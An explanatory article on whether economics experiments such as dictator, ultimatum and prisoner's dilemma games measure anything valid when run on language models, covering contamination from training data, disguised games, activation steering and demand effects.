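# Validity of behavioral-economics experiments run on language models

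## What does it mean to run an economics experiment on a language model?

Behavioral economics studies how people actually make choices involving money, risk or the welfare of others. Much of its evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which people play short games or complete choice tasks with fixed rules for real money. In recent years, researchers have given the same tasks to language models, which are programs trained on text to generate text. They interpret the answers as evidence of fairness, risk attitude, cooperation or strategic skill. Some studies treat these as traits of the model, while others use the answers to predict what people would do. Such an experiment is valid to the extent that its result supports the researchers' interpretation.

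The practice has spread fast. The first draft of *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, written in 2023, used GPT-3. In the 2026 version, Horton, Filippas and Manning describe a literature of thousands of experiments across the social sciences.

### From prompt to data point

The simplest case is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this game to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. The prompt (the text the model receives) describes an anonymous recipient and asks how much of a $100 budget to transfer, but nobody pays out the money.

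A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs the probability that the token comes next. Ordinarily a program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply, such as a sum of dollars, is complete. A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less variable, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token.

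Zhang and colleagues calculated an average transfer from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling an answer. They took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid transfers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and used them to weight the average. Suppose the model gave "50" a probability of 0.6, "40" 0.2 and "30" 0.1, with the rest on tokens that are not numbers. The data point would be (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30) / 0.9, or about $45.60. Their actual result was 46.4 percent of the budget. Human dictators give about 28 percent on average, according to a meta-analysis by the economist Christoph Engel.

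Other researchers let the model write freely. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended replies from eight models and then had each model reduce its own reply to a fixed format: the amount kept, the amount given, or a refusal. They ran ten wordings of the instructions ten times each and discarded refusals and malformed answers, which left at most 100 observations per condition. Letting the model write freely affects the result because the model computes the number partly from the reasoning it has already written, whereas a reading of the first token captures an answer that precedes any written reasoning. Discarding refusals also affects the result, because if a model refuses more often in one condition than in another, the remaining replies are no longer comparable.

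Training sets the model's probabilities in two stages. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text includes people haggling, sharing and complaining about prices, and almost certainly the best-known papers of experimental economics. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model more likely to produce responses like those human annotators preferred. An answer of "50" may therefore reflect both how people write about sharing and what annotators like to see in an assistant.

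### The games

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can reject the proposal, which leaves both with nothing. A proposer may therefore be generous only for fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that motive because the second player cannot reject the division.

In a public goods game, players choose how much to pay into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally among them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) uses a two-player version in which each player starts with $100 and the pool is multiplied by 1.3. Each dollar contributed gives each player 65 cents, so the contributor loses 35 cents while the pair gains 30 cents.

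The prisoner's dilemma presents the same conflict through a choice between two options, cooperating and defecting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a version in which each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

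A lottery choice involves no other player. The chooser either picks between gambles or states a certainty equivalent, which *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) defines as the certain payment that an individual would consider equivalent to the lottery. A one-in-ten chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so someone who values it at $2 is risk-averse and someone who values it at $4 is risk-seeking.

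### Subject use and surrogate use

Affonso had 25 models play 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He studies the models themselves because companies now let them negotiate and buy on behalf of customers. This is subject use, which means running an experiment on a model to learn about the model. Surrogate use means running it to learn how people would behave. The two uses can involve identical prompts, and a single paper can switch from one to the other without notice.

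Horton and colleagues give the best-known defense of using language models as surrogates for people, and they state that they are not trying to study the models' own behavior. Economists have long reasoned with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary agent. They give it preferences and information, then deduce how it would behave. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model can fill the same role as *Homo silicus*, except that researchers simulate its behavior instead of deducing it. They give two reasons to expect the simulation to resemble people. Developers design models to respond to prompts much as a human would, and the training text contains social information, both implicitly, in records of people bargaining and shopping, and explicitly, in published social science. They treat the output as closer to that of a theoretical model than to fact about humans. It can suggest hypotheses and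 help researchers design studies, but researchers must then confirm the findings with real subjects.

One objection is that models learn from what people say, while economists trust what people do. Horton and colleagues reply that the training text also contains purchases, ratings and candid accounts of how people reason about a deal. That is plausible, but a model can contain information about people without expressing it in its default answer. Their own dictator experiment shows this gap. In one choice, the dictator could keep 600 and give 400, or keep 300 and give 700. Over a set of such choices, models without further instructions answered quite differently from the original human subjects and from one another. Llama-3-70B leaned toward its own payoff, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned toward the larger total.

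Agreement improved when the prompt told the model to adopt a persona, such as a character who cares only about fairness or only about its own payoff. For GPT-4o, the mixture of personas that best matched the human choices was 53 percent self-interested, 37 percent concerned with the total payoff and 10 percent averse to inequality. On a new set of two-stage games, such mixtures roughly halved the mean squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094. The case for *Homo silicus* is therefore much stronger for a model with instructions calibrated against human data than for one given only the rules.

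Horton and colleagues also argue that a model's answers should reflect the range of its training data, not just the average. A model trained on millions of reported draws between 0 and 1, for example, would return values across the whole range and not always 0.5. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this holds for human behavior. Over nine prediction tasks, leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation. Centaur-70B, which was further trained on psychology experiments, reached 0.93 but was much worse at predicting individuals.

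Changes over time are harder still to reproduce. In repeated public goods games, people typically contribute less as the rounds go by. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the contributions of eight of eleven models were within a preset margin of the human figure in the first round, but none were within it in the final round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three ended where they began, and one contributed less. In the same environment, a simple programmed rule that cooperates when others do lowered its contributions from 0.48 to 0.07 of the endowment, so the set-up does not prevent the decline.

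These are failures of surrogate use, and they need not count against subject use. A model that splits the money evenly every time is a poor stand-in for a population that gives 28 percent on average and varies widely, but its consistency could still be an accurate and useful finding about the model. Einwiller and colleagues found that the DeepSeek and Claude models they tested hardly moved from an even split. Conversely, Horton's calibrated mixtures predict people better because the instructions override what the model would have done without them, so their success is not evidence about the model's own tendencies.

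### What a valid result requires

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for psychologists, joins two traditions of thinking about validity, one of which comes from mental testing and concerns what a score means. A construct is the trait or capacity that a task is supposed to measure, such as altruism, and construct validity is whether the task does measure it. Lin takes up a strict version of the requirement, that the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A test that meets this requirement for humans may not meet it for a language model. Even in humans, giving in the dictator game is ambiguous. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers read it as altruism, adherence to fairness norms or concern for one's self-image.

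The other tradition comes from the design of experiments and concerns what a study can show about causes. A comparison has internal validity if only the intended change caused the difference between conditions. A result has external validity if it also holds in other wordings, tasks and models and, for surrogate use, among people. Under Lin's framework, stronger claims require more evidence. Describing a model's behavior in psychological terms requires evidence that the measure is sound. Simulating humans also requires a demonstrated match with human data, but the psychological description can be supported without one.

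Zhang and colleagues ran the dictator game with two prompts that differed in a single word, describing the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Average giving was 49.1 percent with "generous" and 22.1 percent with "selfish." The comparison has high internal validity because nothing else in the text changed. But it has little construct validity as a measure of the model's altruism, because a model that had no social preferences but was good at following instructions would produce the same gap. The experimenters instead used the contrast to locate the internal activity that accompanies generous and selfish answers, and it is well suited to that purpose.

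Subject use usually aims to identify a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of circumstances, including untested ones. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Likewise, the claim that a model is fair-minded goes beyond the prompts in the study, and it remains vague until someone states which stakes, descriptions of the game, and recipients it covers.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They wrote each of seven games in 40 wordings with the same payoffs. They estimated a rule linking payoffs to choices from some wordings, applied it to a wording they had held back, and compared the results with those of a rule estimated directly on that wording. The distance between the two results, which ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1, averaged 0.052 for lottery choices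 and 0.525 for the dictator game across four models. By this standard, the models came close to having a consistent disposition toward risk across wordings, but not toward giving.

The test is harsh because its distance measure shows whether predictions differ but not by how much. A shift from $50 to $45 can count as much as a shift from $50 to $5. The four models were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. DeepSeek-R1, the one model in the study trained specifically to reason at length, played only three games, none of which involved sharing.

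### Four explanations of one generous choice

Suppose a model receives the dictator prompt and gives away half. If a stable tendency toward equal division explains this, the model should make similar divisions when the stakes, the recipient and the story change.

The model may instead be recalling the literature. In a transcript from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, the prompt describes a public goods task without naming it, but the model's reply calls it a "Public Goods Game" and notes that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. Recall would not necessarily make the model generous, since the textbook solution of the dictator game is to give zero and the published human average is well below half. But its answer would depend on the game's familiar form, so it might behave differently in a disguised version with the same payoffs.

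Models may also choose fair splits to comply with a perceived request. Asking an assistant how it would divide money with a stranger can seem like asking for a display of fairness, and training on annotators' preferences rewards answers that please. Einwiller and colleagues mention that models may fall back on fairness as a safe answer. This explanation is hard to separate from a stable tendency, because a habit of giving the safe answer could itself be stable. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing what the person asking seems to want, or by having the model divide resources as part of a job in which nobody seems to be asking about fairness.

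Finally, the even split may result from the prompt's wording. Einwiller and colleagues varied the unit of money in their dictator games and found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the unit "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin".

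## Has the model already read the experiment?

Training text covers the classic games, so it may already include an experiment that researchers run on a model. The presence of an experiment, its theory or its results in the training data is called contamination, or data leakage. Contamination inflates a model's score on a mathematics exam, because the model has trained on the answers. A task about sharing or risk has no correct answer, so the effect there depends on what the model learned from the literature.

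### Results, solutions and familiarity

A model may have learned the published human result. If it has learned that human dictators give about 28 percent and answers accordingly, its data will look human whatever its own tendencies are. This is most damaging when the model is used as a surrogate for human subjects, because the match would be excellent in the famous game but might vanish in a new one, where the researcher needs the prediction. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) describes a similar failure. A model instructed to offer between $6 and $9 can reproduce human offers in a $20 dictator game perfectly, but the same instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide.

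A model may instead have learned the theoretical solution, which in these games is usually what players would do if they reasoned perfectly and cared only about their own payoff. For example, they would give nothing as the dictator in the dictator game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Recalling these solutions would make a model look more selfish and calculating than it is in situations it does not recognize.

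Teo (2026) builds a theory on this possibility in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. The theory represents a human choice as s + δ, where s is the textbook solution and δ is the systematic departure that arises because people cannot carry out the full calculation. In this theory, a language model retrieves s from its training text without calculating, so its δ should be close to zero in well-known games. In new games, it has no solution to retrieve and should depart from s in ways that differ from people's.

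The earlier studies that Teo collects only partly fit the theory. Models play closer to theory than people do in the beauty contest, where the winner is whoever guesses closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. But GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, against 37 percent for people, and it was also fairer than people in the dictator game. Both results are further from the textbook solution than the human average is. Recall of theory may well affect how models play games of strategic reasoning, but it cannot explain why they share so much.

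General familiarity with a type of game is less specific than knowledge of a result or a solution. A model might have learned that repeating a successful choice works in coordination games, where players gain by matching each other, without having memorized any particular study. Its data would then lack the confusion and gradual learning of first-time players. Researchers cannot easily remove this kind of knowledge, because it overlaps with understanding the rules.

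### The naming-game dispute

The fullest argument about contamination concerns a coordination game. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put 24 copies of one language model into a group and repeatedly drew two at random to play. Each copy received a shuffled list of ten letters and a record of its last five encounters, and had to pick a letter. If the two picked the same letter, both gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group. With all four models tested, the group still settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds.

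The experimenters also found a collective bias that individual copies did not show at the start. When the only options were the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter it chose M 56.3 percent of the time, and M's advantage grew from there. In a further experiment, they added agents that always used one letter to groups that had already settled on the other. These committed minorities could convert the whole group, but the share needed ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter.

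One of the two objections Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* concerns the rules of the simulation. In the standard naming game, as *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, each player keeps a list of words. The speaker says a word from its list. If the hearer knows the word, both players delete all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. Barrie and Törnberg found this deletion rule in the simulation code and concluded that the model's later use of the same word was trivial.

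The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They say that the rule belongs to the standard game, and that the interesting question is how pairs who first agree on different words come to agree as a group. This is only a partial answer, since simple programmed players who follow the rule also reach agreement. The published prompt, which showed the model the full list of letters every time, is better evidence. In the two-letter tests, Llama-3.1-70B chose the same letter again 99.4 percent of the time after a success and chose the other letter 97.3 percent of the time after a failure.

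A later experiment also suggests that models do not simply follow the textbook rule. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the model chooses whether to accept each word it receives. It sometimes rejected a word already on its list and sometimes replaced its whole list with an unknown word, neither of which the standard game allows.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is contamination. If the model recognizes the set-up, they argue, it may be reproducing outcomes of such games described in its training data, and the observed choices would not distinguish this from a convention that formed during play. To test whether models recognize the set-up, they gave 14 models the description of the game and asked each one three questions ten times. The questions were whether the game resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the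 best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. They used GPT-4.1 to label the answers and checked the labels by hand. Most of the models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the game would converge on one choice.

These answers fall well short of showing that knowledge of the literature drove the play. The question itself indicated that there might be a theory to name. "Coordination game" also does little more than restate rules that reward players for matching, so a model could produce the label from the payoffs alone. GPT-4.1's sample answer did not mention the naming game, whose literature Barrie and Törnberg suspect the models of copying. Barrie and Törnberg also did not check whether the models that more often recognized the game converged faster or differently, a pattern that would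 connect recognition with play.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found a further problem in the answers, where the models had taken "globally" to mean between the two players. They asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Nearly all research on the naming game concerns large groups, so a model drawing on it should have thought of a group. The models had also advised players to keep using the first choice that succeeded. In a group, that advice would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different letters. The groups did agree, so the copies cannot have followed the advice rigidly.

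Their other evidence comes from the original experiment. If the models were reproducing a known pattern of convergence, they should have kept a convention once the group had adopted it, but committed minorities overturned it. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B even abandoned the weaker of two letters with no minority present. Controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 percent for the size of minority needed to overturn a convention. Models copying that published result should have stayed near 25 percent, but their thresholds ranged from 2 to 67 percent.

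This evidence makes it unlikely that the models were replaying a published outcome, but it does not exclude general familiarity with coordination games. The habit of repeating what worked may come from texts on these games. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility, and call the habit a natural inference from the prompt. They say that they were studying groups of AI agents, not using models as stand-ins for people. If the habit did come from such texts, their finding that these groups form conventions would still hold, but a claim that models form conventions for the same reasons as people would not.

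Flint Ashery and colleagues think some games are more vulnerable than theirs to the influence of published results. They chose a game whose options are interchangeable letters because the literature doesn't establish which letter should win. The ultimatum game, by contrast, has a famous human result. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about their choices in that game, and most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis. These answers are weak evidence either way, since a model can give a plausible explanation for its choice without access to what caused it.

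### Disguising the game

A more direct approach is to change how a game looks while keeping its payoffs, and see whether the model's play changes. Rada and Lisý (2026) tried this in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* with tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game in which players take stones from piles. In their version of Nim, whoever takes the last stone loses.

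The researchers disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal sums to 15. Because the number game is itself well known, the researchers also added 5 to every number, which raised the winning sum to 30. In another version, players tried to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps. Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The researchers recorded how often it made a best possible move and how often the summary of its reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

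| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, sum to 30 | Named the game, sum to 30 | Best moves, river story | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 43.5% | 99.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% | 97.8% |

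Good play did not depend on naming the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite seldom named tic-tac-toe in either disguise, yet it played almost perfectly in one and much worse in the other. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in a version of Nim where players add stones instead of removing them, though it named the game in only 75.7 percent of its reasoning summaries. The models did produce more tokens per move when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4, for example, produced about 810 in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,590 in the river story.

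Rada and Lisý concede that their disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The models often recognized the disguised games, and the recognition rates are minimum figures because a model may recognize a game without naming it. Barrie and Törnberg had already doubted that superficial changes, such as replacing the letters with unusual symbols, would hide a game's structure from a model.

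The method is also difficult to apply to economics. Tic-tac-toe tests skill, and a perfect player makes equally good moves in every version, but the dictator game has no best move to check an answer against. If a model gives half in the ordinary version and a fifth in a disguised one, it may have lost access to a memorized norm, or it may have responded to what the new story suggests about who deserves the money. Dong and colleagues found large shifts in dictator choices across wordings with identical payoffs, so a shift alone does not show contamination. A choice that stays the same under several disguises is more informative, provided the experimenter also checks whether the model recognized the game.

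Experimenters do not always make that check. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) relabeled the two options as blue and yellow and left out the name of the game. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while three of the five small models tested cooperated in more than 80 percent of rounds. But the prompt still listed all four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and the experiment did not test whether the models recognized the game. The result shows only that hiding the name did not bring those three models down to the human rate.

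### New results and new games

A model cannot be contaminated with a result that did not exist when its training ended. Researchers can therefore compare a model's performance on experiments from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its developers added no more text. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) made this comparison in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, using 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, they gave GPT-4o a description of the experiment and asked it to choose among the true conclusion, its reverse and no relationship. It was right 78 percent of the time. Its training data ended in October 2023, and it was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year.

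If the model had scored well by remembering results, its accuracy should have fallen on those published after the training cutoff. But publication dates don't reliably show what the model could have seen, because economists commonly circulate working papers for years before a journal publishes them. Some of the 2024 results were probably online in time for training. The task was also easier than three options suggest. Published conclusions usually report an effect, so a model that ignored the "no relationship" option would guess correctly about half the time. Chen and colleagues also asked the model to predict what people did, rather than to make choices itself. A cutoff test of this kind can show that a surrogate hasn't memorized the answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's own choices in a decades-old game come from the literature.

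Unpublished experiments avoid the problem of working papers, as long as nobody has posted the results anywhere. According to Manning and Horton, research by Luke Hewitt and others found that simulated subjects resemble people even in studies absent from the training data. But a new study is usually a variation on earlier ones, so a model that wasn't trained on its results can still draw on similar studies in its training data. The supply of unpublished experiments is also limited, because results published as part of a test can enter the training data of later models. Manning and Horton consider it impossible in practice to guarantee that no test data ever reached a model, even one whose parameters are public.

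Manning and Horton therefore created new games based on the 11–20 game, in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Someone who expects the other player to request 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. The choice therefore measures how many steps ahead a player thinks. Varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the way the game allocates money gave 883,320 games, some cooperative and some zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). The researchers drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

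The simulated players were copies of GPT-4o instructed to reason to various depths, in proportions that the researchers had fitted to human data from the original game. In the average new game, these players gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without such instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, the theoretical solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. So whatever GPT-4o had learned about human play did not carry over well to new games by default. Instructions based on a theory of reasoning helped. Some instructions with no such basis, such as telling the model to act as a particular historical figure, could match people in one version of the 11–20 game but fail in others, so a good match in a single famous game is poor evidence that a model can stand in for people elsewhere.

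Random sampling also deals with stray contamination. If a few of the 883,320 games resemble something in the training data, they appear in the sample in proportion to their number, and the measured accuracy still describes the whole collection. But sampling cannot make the collection unfamiliar to GPT-4o, because all the games derive from one published design and the model was surely trained on text about strategic reasoning in general.

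Barrie and Törnberg see another difficulty in inventing games. To show that models organize themselves as people do, a researcher would need a new game that also captures something worth knowing about human behavior, and would then have to collect the human data. Manning and Horton did this work for surrogate use. Subject use requires less, since a new game can show how a model behaves without human data for comparison. Even then, a change in behavior may come from the new game's complexity as much as from its novelty.

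### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning can show that it recognized an experiment, as it did in the disguised board games, but reasoning that doesn't mention the experiment is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognize it. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Walsh and Barkett (2026) did this in *Representation Without Control* for a published bias called the realization effect. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as on shares they still hold, but less risk once they have realized the loss by closing the account.

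Walsh and Barkett first presented 25 models with realized and unrealized gains and losses and asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The models' bets varied with the descriptions, but not in the way people's do. The models bet more after large realized losses than after small ones, whereas research on people would predict more caution. A leading economics journal published the effect in 2016, so it was probably in the models' training data. Training on descriptions of a human bias evidently does not ensure that a model will display it.

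The researchers then examined Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They recorded its activations at one layer for 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was realized or still on paper. They subtracted the average for one kind from the average for the other to get a direction in activation space, and scored prompts by their position along it. The realized version scored higher than the paper version in 91.1 percent of a new set of pairs, so the distinction could be read from the model's activations.

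To find out whether the distinction affected the bets, Walsh and Barkett pushed the activations along this direction while the model was answering, a technique called steering. If the bets depended on this signal, pushing one way should raise them and pushing the other way should lower them. The median bet did not change at any strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they pushed. Prompts with higher scores did get higher bets, by about 84 francs per standard deviation, but this correlation was misleading because it almost disappeared after they accounted for the topic and the amounts in the prompts.

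The failure of steering is hard to interpret because steering also did little in a check where it should have worked. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether an outcome was realized or on paper, steering raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 percent, and the model's accuracy was near chance throughout. The intervention, which covered one layer of one small model, may have been too weak or in the wrong place to change anything.

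Contamination can also be tested experimentally. Suppose researchers found an activation pattern that appears whenever a model is given a famous game. That would be better evidence of recognition than a questionnaire, because it would not require a leading question. To show that recognition affects the model's choices, they would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the model divides the money differently.

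### Can a paper about a bias create the bias?

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B new text and measured how it changed the models' choices, rather than looking for traces of text from their training.

In one experiment, the models read about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, of exactly equal value. They also read that people preferred one of them, for instance choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure amount in a single currency. When the sure amount was also 10, the reported preference changed the choice in 37.5 percent of runs. When the sure amount was worth half the lottery's expected value, the preference still changed the choice in 17.0 percent of runs.

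In the next version, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do that if the currencies are equal, so the choice is no evidence of which one they like and gives no reason to follow the crowd. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as before. In all of its written answers in this condition, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred that currency.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, using coin tosses that would win $6 or lose a smaller or larger amount. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its loss aversion is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35, meaning that a loss counts about a third more than an equal gain. Before choosing, the models read about a fictitious experiment. Qwen scored 1.74 after reading that people had been loss-averse and about 0.94 after reading that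 they had sought out gains. The number of participants in the experiment, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

Finally, the prompt contained the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion, which disagree about its size. GPT-4o's own loss aversion followed the estimate in the review it was given. It scored 1.79 with the review that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 with the one that put it at 1.07. With the full papers in place of the abstracts, the scores were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's scores differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

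The experiments support that conclusion for papers in the prompt, although the prompt in the last one told the models to answer using only the information provided, which explains part of the result. The experiments do not show that papers in the training data work the same way, and the control condition suggests that their effect is much weaker. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included a great deal about loss aversion, since research on it goes back to the 1970s and the largest of the three reviews alone draws on 150 studies. Yet with no paper in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 1.09, which means it showed hardly any loss aversion in these lotteries, whereas adding one abstract to the prompt produced a lot.

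Experimenters should keep descriptions of earlier findings out of the prompt. They should also keep the model from reaching those findings through web search, since a model that can search during a task may find the original study.

### When prior knowledge does no harm

Barrie and Törnberg themselves point out that people also learn from social science. They cite 1991 research by John Carter and Michael Irons as evidence that economics students play closer to equilibrium than others. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who observed that social science concepts can enter and change the practices they describe. If economists accept results from students who have taken a game theory course, it may seem unfair to reject results from a model trained on the textbook.

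The comparison with human subjects has limits. An experimenter can recruit people who have never taken economics and compare them with people who have. Only some people in a human pool will know the game, but every answer sampled from a model comes from the same training, so collecting more answers doesn't reduce the contamination. A student who knows the theory still provides evidence of how some people behave, while a model that recites a human average only repeats a published number.

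When the model itself is the subject of study, however, its prior knowledge can be part of what the researcher wants to measure. A company that lets a model negotiate with suppliers deploys it with everything it has read about bargaining. If that reading makes the model accept poor offers, the company will lose money, and an experiment on a copy without the reading would mispredict the model's behavior. Contamination is not a problem here as long as the knowledge affects the model's behavior on the job in the same way as it did in the experiment.

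A model may recognize an ultimatum game when the prompt sets out the usual rules, and then accept any positive amount because that is the textbook solution. A supplier's email that gives a final price and a deadline has a similar structure but doesn't look like the textbook game, so the model may respond to it differently. A company that wants to forecast what the model will accept from suppliers would do better to test it on such emails.

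## Does the model guess what the experimenter wants?

People in an experiment often try to work out what it is about, and some then do what they think the researcher wants to see. Psychologists call the resulting change in behavior a demand effect. For example, someone given $10 and asked how much to pass to a stranger may conclude that the study is about generosity and give more than they would in private.

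The usual remedy is blinding, or withholding the experiment's design from the subject. In a pricing study, each shopper sees one price and doesn't learn that other shoppers see different ones. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) add that blinding keeps the task closer to ordinary life, where shoppers aren't told that a price is part of an experiment.

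Prompts vary in how much they reveal about the experiment. The ultimatum game prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) begins by telling the model that it is in an economic experiment "called the Ultimatum Game." Huang and colleagues tell the model that it is playing an economics game, while Zhang and colleagues mention neither a game nor an experiment. Even Zhang and colleagues' prompt hints at an experiment, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory asks for $100 to be split with an unnamed player. Experimenters can easily hide which versions of the task exist and how they differ, but hiding that there is an experiment is much harder.

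### What a blinded model fills in

Gui and Toubia argue that hiding the design creates a problem with models that it does not create with people. A human shopper has a past, a budget and a usual store before the researcher picks a price, so random assignment makes the shoppers who see a high price similar, on average, to those who see a low one. A simulated shopper has only the details in the prompt, and the model tends to fill in the rest with whatever usually accompanies them. In its training text, expensive goods tend to be fresher or to sit beside expensive rivals, so changing the price in the prompt also changes the circumstances the model fills in. This confounds price with circumstances, so the researcher cannot tell which of the two changed the answer, and the comparison loses its internal validity.

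If a model treats a higher price as a sign of fresher milk, its simulated purchases can rise with price even when every shopper dislikes paying more. Suppose shoppers buy fresh milk 90 percent of the time at $2 and 60 percent at $4, and nearly expired milk 30 percent of the time at $2 and 10 percent at $4. If half the milk is fresh at either price, purchases fall from 60 percent at $2 to 35 percent at $4. Now suppose the model simulates purchases as if only 20 percent of the milk were fresh at $2, but 90 percent at $4. Its simulated purchases rise from 42 percent to 55 percent.

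Gui and Toubia express the difference in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase Y when someone sets the price to D. The model may instead supply P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D, given everything that price implies about other conditions. A prompt that gives a price and asks whether the customer buys fits both questions. Because their correct answers differ, the same answer can't be right for both, however advanced the model is.

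That proof is sound, but it rules out only a model that answers both questions correctly from the same words. A better model could still learn to read such prompts as experiments and answer the researcher's question every time.

### The experiment with 40 products

To test whether this happens, Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They first had GPT-4o-mini fill in blanks about the shopping trip. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher figures for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. These inferences are reasonable in a real store, but in an experiment today's price cannot affect what the customer paid last time.

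The researchers then asked the model whether it would buy each product at each price, repeating each question 50 times. They also asked 1,000 Americans similar questions, showing each person every product once at a random price. As the price rose, the share of people willing to buy fell, while the share of the model's answers in favor of buying first rose and then fell. The model's pattern held when the researchers dropped the price of zero, which training text seldom covers.

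The model's purchase probabilities differed from the human ones by an average of 0.532 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that always answered "50 percent" would have done better, because it can never be wrong by more than 0.5. The cause of the failure is less certain, because the blanks and the purchases came from separate prompts. The model links price to other circumstances, but nobody has shown how much this contributes to its implausible demand curve.

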